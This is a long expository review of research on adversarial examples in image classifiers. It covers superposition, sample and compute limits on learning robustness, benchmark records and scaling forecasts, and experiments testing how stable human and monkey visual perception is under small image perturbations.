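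Overlap causes interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the layer's state as h = Σ a<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>, where v<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, and a<sub>i</sub> is its strength. Reading off the strength of feature j gives

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

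The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small on ordinary inputs because most features are absent from any one picture. An attacker can switch on a combination of features that no ordinary picture contains, so that the small terms add up.

For a linear network we can calculate the best attack exactly. Let each input value x<sub>i</sub> push the hidden layer along a direction v<sub>i</sub>, so that h = Σ x<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>, and let the score of class c be w<sub>c</sub>·h. To switch the label from class j to class k, an attacker has to raise the difference between their scores. A change δ raises it by

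$$(w_k-w_j)\cdot\sum_i\delta_i v_i=\sum_i\delta_i\;v_i\cdot(w_k-w_j)$$

A change of fixed Euclidean length has the largest effect when each δ<sub>i</sub> is proportional to v<sub>i</sub>·(w<sub>k</sub> − w<sub>j</sub>), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If different classes have perpendicular directions, this dot product is zero for every input except those belonging to the two classes. If the directions overlap, the attacker also gains by changing inputs unrelated to either class.

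This example has five classes with one input value each, and the true class is the one with the largest value. The hidden layer has two dimensions, and the five directions are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. The table shows the best attack from class 1 to class 2, up to the point where their scores are equal.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
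| Input before | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input after | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Score before | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.15 |
| Score after | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.13 | −0.40 | −0.13 |

The change has a length of 0.19, and its largest parts are to classes 3 and 5. Any further push in the same direction makes the network answer "class 2", although class 1 still has by far the largest input. With five hidden dimensions and perpendicular directions, the attacker would need a change of length 0.35, which would also change the true class.

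### Experiments that vary superposition

Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks on a task of this kind and compared the attacks that projected gradient descent found with the calculated ones. The cosine similarity between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with about 0 for random changes. This confirms the calculation but is little evidence about the cause of fragility, since the same formula gives the best attack on any linear network, with or without overlap.

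Their test of transfer is more informative. When the input values varied independently, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their directions differently, and attacks on one fooled another only 5% of the time. The rate rose to 33% when the team made inputs occur in pairs. When they correlated all the classes in a ring, so that neighbours often occurred together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. The structure of the data can therefore make attacks transfer by fixing which directions interfere.

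To remove superposition, the team gave the network as many hidden dimensions as classes. The network learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The team counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's label without changing the true class. When they added classes but kept the number of hidden dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily.

This is good evidence that superposition can make a network fragile, but the experiment also changed whether the network could classify every input correctly. A linear network can do so if it has enough hidden dimensions, but not if it has far fewer than there are classes. Removing superposition therefore removed all the network's errors, and a classifier that makes no errors cannot fail by this standard. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes the related criticism that the test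 changes the network's width relative to the number of classes and does not show what effect perpendicular directions would have at a fixed width.

Overlap is also not always harmful. When three classes have directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, every pair overlaps, but the presence of one class lowers the scores of the other two equally. This interference never changes which of the two ranks higher, so an attacker can't exploit it. The harm therefore depends on how the directions are arranged as well as how many there are.

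Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on real pictures and narrowed the last layer before the class scores. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of the uninvolved classes. For example, an attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions in that layer, but only 0.16 with ten. Part of this difference arises because two dimensions leave ten scores few ways to change. The two-dimensional network also classified only 58.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one.

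Networks without a narrowed layer showed the effect only under strong weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Between the weakest and strongest penalties tested, the number of dimensions the last layer effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlap in the last layer therefore explains little about attacks on a lightly penalised CIFAR-10 network, although features in earlier layers may still interfere. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and that it may matter most in networks short of capacity.

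Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, consider a stronger claim, that superposition may be the main cause. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks stored more of them, and attacks damaged the reconstruction more. But vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, which interfere less.

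Causation also ran the other way, since adversarial training made these networks store fewer features per dimension. The ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as the robust ones. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence about superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on robust versions of ResNet18, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They had no way to reduce superposition in ResNet18 and see whether robustness followed.

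*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training reduced superposition when the task was demanding for the network's size, but could increase the number of features on simple tasks. This suggests that a network can become more robust while storing more features.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two explanations. Using Gorton and Lewis's set-up, Elimadi made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones representing non-robust features. At each of four levels of rarity, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. At two of these levels, a network with ordinary training dropped none. On this view, robust training reduces superposition because it discards fragile features, leaving fewer to store.

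The toy data made this result likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack budget was roughly five to eight times the size of a typical weak feature, so an attacker could easily overwhelm a weak feature. The task also had no labels, so "non-robust" meant only "small". The result shows that the two explanations can describe the same process, but not that they do in an image classifier.

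### Do neurons with one job rule out interference?

Superposition became popular partly because it explained why many neurons, the units that compute the numbers inside a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons' responses are less mixed than researchers had thought.

In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, an early image classifier that had supplied much of the evidence for it. Almost none of the neurons in the classifier's last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, extends the argument to language models but calls the essay a working hypothesis. *LLMs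 are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) summarises the argument as saying that about 90% of neurons have one main job if we count positive and negative activity separately.

Others have reached similar conclusions about language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely using neurons as using the features of sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a study from Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and a question about the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

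These findings weaken one argument for superposition, but they don't rule out overlapping directions. A neuron can have a single function and still add its output to a space shared by too many neurons. Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers have 12 layers of 1,536 neurons, or 18,432 in all, and every neuron adds its output to the same running total of 384 numbers, so their output directions must overlap. The class directions in a standard ResNet-18 must also overlap, because it computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers.

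The findings also describe ordinary inputs, on which interference should be small anyway, but an attacker searches for the unusual combination that makes many small overlaps add up. The number of neurons at work may matter here. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a language model needs at each step to keep its predictions almost unchanged, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

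The two sides disagree about why robust networks are easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis attribute this to reduced superposition, while Cammarata obtained interpretable neurons by changing the network's design, without robust training. If neurons that mix unrelated features were a main cause of fragility, Cammarata's more interpretable image networks should be noticeably harder to attack than InceptionV1.

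### Changing the data, the objective or the width

None of these causes follows from the dimension of the image space alone. If fragile patterns in the data are responsible, training on pictures in which those patterns no longer predict the label should produce more robust networks, as it did with the rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures. Knowing which patterns to remove is harder because, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, nothing in the data marks a pattern as fragile. People decide which changes to a picture should not matter, and a network can learn this only if we build it into the training.

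If the training objective causes the fragility, adversarial training is the obvious remedy, because it penalises features that an attacker can reverse. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the network then loses the accuracy that those features provided. That loss may be acceptable if the goal is concept alignment, since a network that relies on patterns no person can see may agree with people on ordinary pictures but uses different features to do so. How much robustness adversarial training can achieve with limited data and computing power is a separate problem.

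If limited width is responsible, wider layers or weaker weight decay should help. This remedy has the weakest evidence. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already have many more dimensions in their last layer than the ten classes need, yet their robust accuracy is close to zero, so extra width in that layer is clearly not enough. We don't know how much width the earlier layers would need, because nobody has a complete list of their features.

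## Can training find a robust classifier where one exists?

Building the robust classifier in Pal and colleagues' existence proof requires knowing where each class lies. A training procedure has to work this out from limited examples and computing power, usually with a network of fixed size. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was fragile: there may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too many examples, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

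### Robustness can take more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar et al., 2018) studies two classes that are spherical Gaussians in d dimensions, one centred at θ and the other at −θ. A typical coordinate of θ has size 1, while the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of order d<sup>1/4</sup>. The class is therefore hard to tell from one coordinate but can be identified from all of them together.

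The learner estimates θ by reversing the sign of the examples from the second class and then averaging all the examples. It labels a new input by checking whether the input points toward the estimate or away from it. In this model, one example is enough for 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs. For 99% robust accuracy against changes of up to ε per coordinate, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to ε<sup>2</sup>√d, once ε is large enough to matter.

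An estimate from one example is mostly noise. This hardly matters on ordinary inputs, because the errors in thousands of coordinates cancel out. But an attacker who knows the estimate can shift every coordinate of an input against it, so noise in the estimate makes the attack stronger. The table shows the effect for ε = 0.25, an eighth of the typical gap between the two class centres in one coordinate. The noise has a standard deviation of 4.7 in the first row and 12.5 in the second.

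| Dimensions | Accuracy after one example | Robust accuracy after one example | Examples needed for 99% robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 99% | 54% | 5 |
| 150,528 | 99% | about 0% | 13 |

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better than averaging, however much computing power it has. With fewer than about ε<sup>2</sup>√d/log d examples, up to a constant factor, any method's expected robust accuracy is at most about 50% and can be far lower. In the proof, the attacker uses the training examples to estimate each class's centre, then shifts both classes so that these estimates meet at the origin. The two classes then look the same on average, and no classifier can do better than guessing. The same shift works against every method trained on those examples, so the model also explains why attacks transfer between networks.

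This lower limit is weak for images of realistic size. For ε = 0.25, with the noise scaled as in the table, the formula in the proof rules out robust learning from a single example only when the dimension reaches about a million.

The gap also depends on the kind of data. If every coordinate is either −1 or 1, rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for robust accuracy. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and adding a similar step to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed. Adding one to a CIFAR-10 network made no significant difference.

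Networks trained on CIFAR-10 seem to have too few examples to learn robustness. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained one that resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of new ones. The network was evidently large enough to be robust on the images it had seen. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

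Later results on RobustBench are consistent with this. The 2024 entry *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* reaches 57.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained without extra images. A network with fewer layers reaches 67.73% when trained with the same method and 20 million synthetic images.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that if a robust classifier exists, the number of examples needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. A candidate that often fails under attack will probably also do so on a modest sample, so a learner can test them all and keep the best. For the two clouds, a number of examples proportional to d is enough. The proof assumes that the possible data distributions are not too varied, for instance that neural networks of limited size could generate them. But testing every candidate can take exponentially long.

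### The search itself can be too hard

Bubeck and colleagues built a task with a hidden pattern to show that this difficulty is sometimes unavoidable. In most directions, the inputs are bell-curve noise. In a few hidden directions, the points gather in clusters, and the clusters of one class fall between those of the other. Anyone who knew these directions could separate the classes robustly. But they spaced and weighted the clusters so that their average, variance and many higher moments match those of a bell curve, so a learner that checks the wrong direction detects almost nothing unusual.

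They then added one coordinate that reveals the label. It is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A simple linear classifier can learn this quickly, but an attacker can flip its prediction by changing that coordinate by ρ. The coordinate is an extreme case of a non-robust feature, because a robust alternative exists but is very hard to find.

About d examples contain enough information to find the hidden directions, but Bubeck and colleagues proved that any algorithm in the statistical query model needs an exponential number of steps. Such an algorithm can only ask for averages over the data, each given with a small error, and never sees individual examples. Most standard learning methods fit this description, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks.

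The proof needs no unproved assumption about which problems are hard, but it leaves open whether another kind of algorithm could succeed. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) largely rules this out, given a standard assumption from cryptography. It presents a task where some classifier withstands changes about as large as the inputs, but learning that classifier is computationally hard.

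Both teams designed their tasks to be difficult, and the 2018 statistical query paper names natural data as the most important open question. Photographs are probably easier. In the constructed task, no efficient statistical query method can do appreciably better than guessing under attack. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, adversarial training reaches 73.71%.

### How large does the network have to be?

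Even with enough data and computing power, a network may be the wrong size to be robust. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, studied networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that for some specially chosen labelling rules and data distributions, a network of a given size can label every training and test point correctly, but any network of that size will mislabel some of those points after a tiny change to them. A network of a different size labels all the points correctly and resists small changes. Adversarial training cannot solve this problem, because the result covers every setting of the weights.

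The theorem holds even for inputs with two dimensions, so it doesn't depend on high-dimensional geometry. It does require a huge amount of data. The number of points must exceed a constant times

$$\big[(N_1+1)(N_2+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}$$

where the N's are the numbers of units in the hidden layers. For eight hidden layers of 1,000 units, this is about 10<sup>36</sup> points, apart from the constant. The guaranteed stability of the other network also shrinks with the fourth power of the number of points, which here means changes of around 10<sup>−144</sup>. The theorem shows that fixing a network's size in advance can make robustness impossible, but it doesn't explain why image classifiers fail at 8/255.

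Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić also proved that for some standard training problems, nearly optimal networks exist but no randomised algorithm can compute one with probability above one half.

A result with more bearing on practical networks comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. It concerns the Lipschitz constant, the largest amount by which a function's output can change per unit of distance moved by the input. A small constant means that small changes have small effects. If a model with p parameters (adjustable numbers, such as weights) fits n examples in d dimensions closely enough, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

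$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting n labels normally takes about n parameters. Fitting them smoothly takes about nd, which is d times as many.

The proof uses concentration of measure again. On concentrated data, the output of any one function with Lipschitz constant L is almost the same nearly everywhere, so the chance that it matches n random labels of +1 and −1 is at most about e<sup>−nd/L²</sup>. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e<sup>p</sup> noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L<sup>2</sup>.

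The result assumes that the data is concentrated, or a mixture of concentrated parts, and that the model's output depends smoothly on parameters of limited size. It also assumes that the labels contain noise and that the model fits them with error below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training before the model fits the labels this closely could avoid the limit.

They also applied the formula to real data, which they called highly speculative. They replaced d with a smaller effective dimension, because images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. For MNIST, this gave an estimate of one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, the estimate was 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust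 networks at the time had between 100 million and one billion.

The ImageNet estimate is hard to rely on because it assumes concentrated data, and photographs may not be concentrated enough. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that about n parameters may be enough on a general distribution. However, *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that later work extends the law from the squared error that Bubeck and Sellke mainly used to the losses common in classification.

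A smooth fit to the training examples also does not guarantee robust accuracy on new pictures. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function with about nd parameters that places a smooth bump on each training example and is zero elsewhere. It fits every label and changes slowly, but it cannot classify pictures far from those examples.

### Current records

The table shows accuracy on unaltered pictures and robust accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm. The CIFAR results come from RobustBench. The ImageNet results come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which tested four robust networks on 1,000 randomly chosen pictures.

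| Pictures and budget | Network | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best 2020 entry | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Leader, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-101, 45 million parameters | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, 197 million parameters | 79.7% | 62.3% |

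The ImageNet figures come from only 1,000 pictures, so their margin of error is about three percentage points. The ImageNet budget is also half the CIFAR one, so the scores are not directly comparable.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered pictures and robust accuracy rose together. A trade-off like the one Tsipras and colleagues described may still exist, but the early robust networks were clearly not at its limit. Robust networks are still less accurate than standard ones on unaltered pictures, by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet according to Bunzel.

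Larger training runs have helped on ImageNet too. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) adversarially trained a large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a web-scale image dataset, and beat the previous record for ℓ∞ robust accuracy by 11.4 points.

Progress on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has stopped for now. Bunzel's July 2026 survey lists no entry later than 2024. The problem may have become too hard or expensive, or researchers may have moved on to other benchmarks.

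### A forecast of the cost

The current CIFAR-10 leader came out of an attempt to predict how far adversarial training could go. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

L is the combined loss on ordinary and attacked test pictures, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that remains however large they become. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resemble real ones. The formula predicted the results for two sources of synthetic pictures that the team had left out of the fit.

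According to the formula, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the pictures are good. The previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its dataset. Using the same amount of computation, the team trained a network of 79 million parameters on more pictures and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. So the previous record was not limited by too few parameters. The team then reached the 73.71% record by using more computation for training.

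Even with unlimited and perfectly realistic pictures, the formula's predicted robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, which is also the team's estimate for people. Getting near that level would take roughly 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or by the team's estimate 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Training the record network took a little over 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

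Such a long extrapolation deserves caution, especially because it rests on one family of networks and one style of training. The plateau also comes partly from the formula, which assumes a floor. The team fitted a simpler curve without a floor, and for one source of pictures it predicted a loss of 0.50 at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, below the formula's floor of 0.56 for the same pictures. The data therefore show that further gains in robustness took more and more compute, but they don't establish where the gains stop.

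No leaderboard result since 2024 has contradicted the forecast, but none has severely tested it either. No later entry reports training at close to the scale needed to tell a plateau from a slow rise.

### Ceiling, climb or faulty test?

The record score doesn't appear to be a limit set by geometry. Prescott and colleagues' estimate of concentration allows almost 94% robust accuracy at this perturbation budget, and even Zhang and Evans's stricter estimate allows 82%. The score has also kept rising whenever researchers used more data and computing power.

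Some of the record network's failures under attack are due to flaws in the test, because Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures it got wrong to be invalid. If people labelled all the other attacked pictures correctly, their average score on the whole test would be 90.46%. This is close to the plateau in the formula, which the team takes as a sign that invalid pictures cause the plateau. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the human score depends on pictures built to fool one particular network. That score also doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks aimed at them.

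However, bad test pictures explain little of the gap between the network and people. Without the 727 pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

The network's accuracy on unaltered pictures is 93.68%, so 632 of its 2,629 failures are pictures that it mislabels without any attack. Even if these don't overlap with the 727 invalid pictures, 1,270 failures remain in which the picture still shows its original class and the network labelled it correctly before the attack. These are almost half of the failures, and they are real errors that a better classifier could avoid.

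The record suggests that training can close most of the remaining gap in robustness, but only with much more compute. The faulty test matters mainly at the highest accuracies. Given the compute requirements in the forecast, larger training runs alone will not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the field needs more efficient training methods, better network designs, and attacks that don't change the correct label.

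## How stable are human concepts under small changes to an image?

To judge whether a network matches a human concept, we need to know how much a picture can change before people label it differently. Bartoldson and colleagues report human accuracy of about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, but they designed those attacks to fool a network. Since nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement, researchers use a network's gradient to alter pictures and then show them to people. This method can find weak points in human vision, but it can't show that there are none, because the network's gradient may miss them.

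### Changes designed with a robust network

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, asked 119 people recruited online to sort pictures into nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Each 224-by-224-pixel picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and people had unlimited time to answer. The team had altered most of the pictures, each by attacking one of four networks of the same design. One network had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

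The most effective changes came from the network trained with a budget of 3. At a length of 30, they stopped people from giving the original answer on about 90% of trials. Someone guessing among nine answers would miss the original 89% of the time, so this figure doesn't show that people saw a different animal. Better evidence comes from a second test, in which the team picked a wrong answer in advance and designed the change to produce it. People gave that answer on about 60% of trials, compared with 11% for guessing.

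The direction of the change mattered far more than its length. Changes of the same length designed with the ordinary network had almost no effect in either test, and the team estimated that people also tolerate random noise up to that length. Blending in a photograph of the chosen animal, within the same length limit, did not work either. The effect differed little between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it does not depend on people getting only a glimpse.

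The starting picture mattered less than one might expect. People gave the answer the team had chosen on 55% of trials when the team started from assorted photographs found online, and on 70% when it started from pure noise. The noise result warrants some caution, because many of those pictures were not convincing animals. People could not answer "none of these", so a faint hint of a frog may have been enough for them to choose "frog".

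People were more robust than the robust network, but not by a large factor. A change had to be about twice as long to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second network with the same design and training. This comparison probably overstates how robust people are, since the network used to design the changes resembled the second network more than it resembled a human brain. Changes designed with a better model of human vision might disrupt people's answers at shorter lengths.

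### What a length of 30 allows

A change of length 30, spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 values, alters each one by about 20 of 255 grey levels, which is plainly visible. It is also nearly a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which Gaziv and colleagues put at about 130. The squared length of a change is the sum of the squared changes to each value, so an attacker could instead use a change of this length to replace a square roughly 52 pixels wide, about 5% of a typical picture, with part of another photograph.

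Tramèr and colleagues had raised this problem before. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that Tramèr's group showed that an ℓ2 budget above 20 makes it trivial to fool people by pasting in a target object. The blending test does not answer this objection, because blending spreads the second photograph thinly over the whole picture, while pasting concentrates the change in one place.

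So when people change their answer at a length of 30, they may be right. Their judgement defines the correct label in any case, so these experiments locate the boundaries of human concepts rather than count human errors. The boundaries are surprisingly close to ordinary photographs in many directions. They may not be close in every direction, and Gaziv and colleagues take the 60% figure to suggest that some categories cannot be reached from some pictures.

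Even changes within the limits that benchmarks treat as harmless can alter what people see in an image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a robust classifier in which no pixel value changed by more than 8/255. One attack altered a picture of a house so that both the classifier and most human observers called it a road, and another turned a sea into a mountain. Bartoldson and colleagues had found similar cases among their 727 invalid pictures.

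### Smaller changes, weaker effects

Ordinary networks are poor guides to where people draw the boundaries between concepts, but image changes designed to fool these networks do influence people somewhat. Elsayed and colleagues first showed this in 2018. They altered pictures so that a set of networks misclassified them, for example classifying a dog as a cat. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut short its processing. The 38 participants then chose between "dog" and "cat". Their error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher than when the same change was added upside down.

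*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports this experiment again and points out its weaknesses. The changes went up to 32 grey levels per value, well above the usual limits. They might also have hidden parts of the dog without making it more like a cat. With unlimited time, people still made slightly more errors on the altered pictures than on the control pictures (13.5% against 8.9%), which fits that explanation.

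The researchers therefore designed three experiments with smaller changes, of 2 to 16 grey levels, and no time limit. In each, almost 400 participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Since both versions showed the same object, participants could not use the original content to choose between them.

| The two versions | Choices favouring the networks' answer, above the 50% expected by chance | Possible objection |
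|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 3 to 5 points | The change may only sharpen or blur the cat |
| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object with that change mirrored | 5 to 7 points | The first version looks more distorted |
| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object pushed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points | The question is an odd one |

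The last design controls best for image quality. People judged the same kind of pair under both questions, "more like a cat?" and "more like a truck?", and their choices shifted with the question. Someone who always picked the cleaner picture would have scored 50% on average. For the mirrored design, a separate control confirmed that people found the first version more distorted, but it also showed that distortion did not explain their choices.

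The effects are real but small. With changes of 2 grey levels, people in the last experiment chose the networks' answer on 52% of trials, while a network that had played no part in designing the changes chose it on 85.3%. Even at 16 grey levels, people rarely mislabelled an altered picture when they saw it alone. In these 256 by 256 pictures, a change of that size can be up to 27.8 long, which is almost the length at which changes designed with a robust network altered most answers.

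This also explains why Gaziv and colleagues found almost no effect from an ordinary network. Asking people to name an animal detects only changes strong enough to make them give a different name, while asking them to choose between two versions can detect a slight bias. Some of the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features may therefore slightly influence human vision too. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle regularities in natural images. People preferred the versions designed with vision transformers to those designed with convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture. The transformers' changes followed the edges of objects more closely.

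### Guessing a machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can tell what a network has mistaken a picture for. In most of their eight experiments, participants tried to "think like a machine" and guess the network's label. When shown artificial patterns that a network had labelled "bagel", "pinwheel" and so on, participants chose the network's label over a random one 74% of the time. When shown altered digits, 89% of participants matched the network more often than chance would predict.

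Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. Counting the participants who beat chance doesn't measure how far they beat it. In a version with 48 possible labels, two matches in 48 pictures were enough for a participant to count as agreeing with the network, and 45% of blindfolded participants would have met that threshold. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of pictures, against 2% by chance, and nobody in either group given this task matched it on half. For the altered digits, average agreement was 16%, against 11% by chance.

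They then tested whether people had relied on superficial clues. One pattern was a fluorescent orange curve that a network had labelled "volcano". Participants had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can include a shape like that. Over ten such patterns, agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, agreement was 49.8%. People seem to use colour and shape to rule out bad answers, which they can do without recognising the object the network identified.

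Zhou and Firestone's results therefore give little evidence about where human boundaries lie. A person can guess that a machine misread a 4 as a 7 and still see a 4. Zhou and Firestone also discuss very faint changes, like those that led a network to label a picture of a panda a gibbon. They doubt that anyone could find the gibbon, and suggest that the reason may be the limits of the eye rather than the concept of a panda. Some such changes are too small to alter any pixel on the screen. Human concepts may be stable partly because fine detail is lost before recognition begins, whereas a network usually receives the exact numbers that encode the image.

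### Neurons in the monkey brain

Recordings from monkeys show that the eye does not remove all small changes to an image. Guo and colleagues placed electrodes in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. They fitted a robust network to predict the activity at 21 recording sites and used it to design changes to pictures. They then showed the altered pictures to the monkey and refitted the network to the new responses. They repeated this over six days, and the changes became more effective as the network improved.

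Relative to its normal range, a typical site reacted about a tenth as strongly to these changes as a unit in an ordinary network did to attacks of the same length. Units in two robust networks reacted slightly less than the neurons did. The neurons may be more sensitive than measured, because the team used an imperfect model to design the attacks on them but could attack the networks directly.

Each site responded more strongly to some categories of object than to others, but very short changes to a picture could override these preferences. On average, a change of length 4 made a site respond to a picture from a category that normally produced a weak response as if the picture came from the site's preferred category. For one site, a length of only 2.5 was enough. At length 10, the altered pictures produced stronger responses than the sites' preferred categories did, yet usually did not look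 like those categories.

People hardly notice the smallest of these changes. When Guo and colleagues showed 50 people two pictures in quick succession, they detected a change of length 1 with 51% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) reports pilot data in which even a change of length 5 was below the threshold for noticing.

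Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why perception seems stable even though these neurons are so sensitive. Perception may be less stable than it seems, or the brain may correct for disturbances by combining many neurons. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the second. In one experiment, nearly invisible changes to images raised the activity of chosen neural sites by an average of 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations of their normal responses, while nearby sites changed little. The team suggests that many states of this brain area may correspond to the same percept. They did not test perception, though, so the changes could have subtly affected what the animals saw.

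These experiments also help show whether a robust network's gradient is a reasonable substitute for a person's. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two networks, one ordinary and one robust, that predicted monkey neurons' responses to natural photographs about equally well. They used each network to make series of pictures meant to raise or lower a neuron's activity in steps. The correlation between intended and actual activity averaged 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the ordinary one in the first monkey, and 0.71 and 0.31 in the second.

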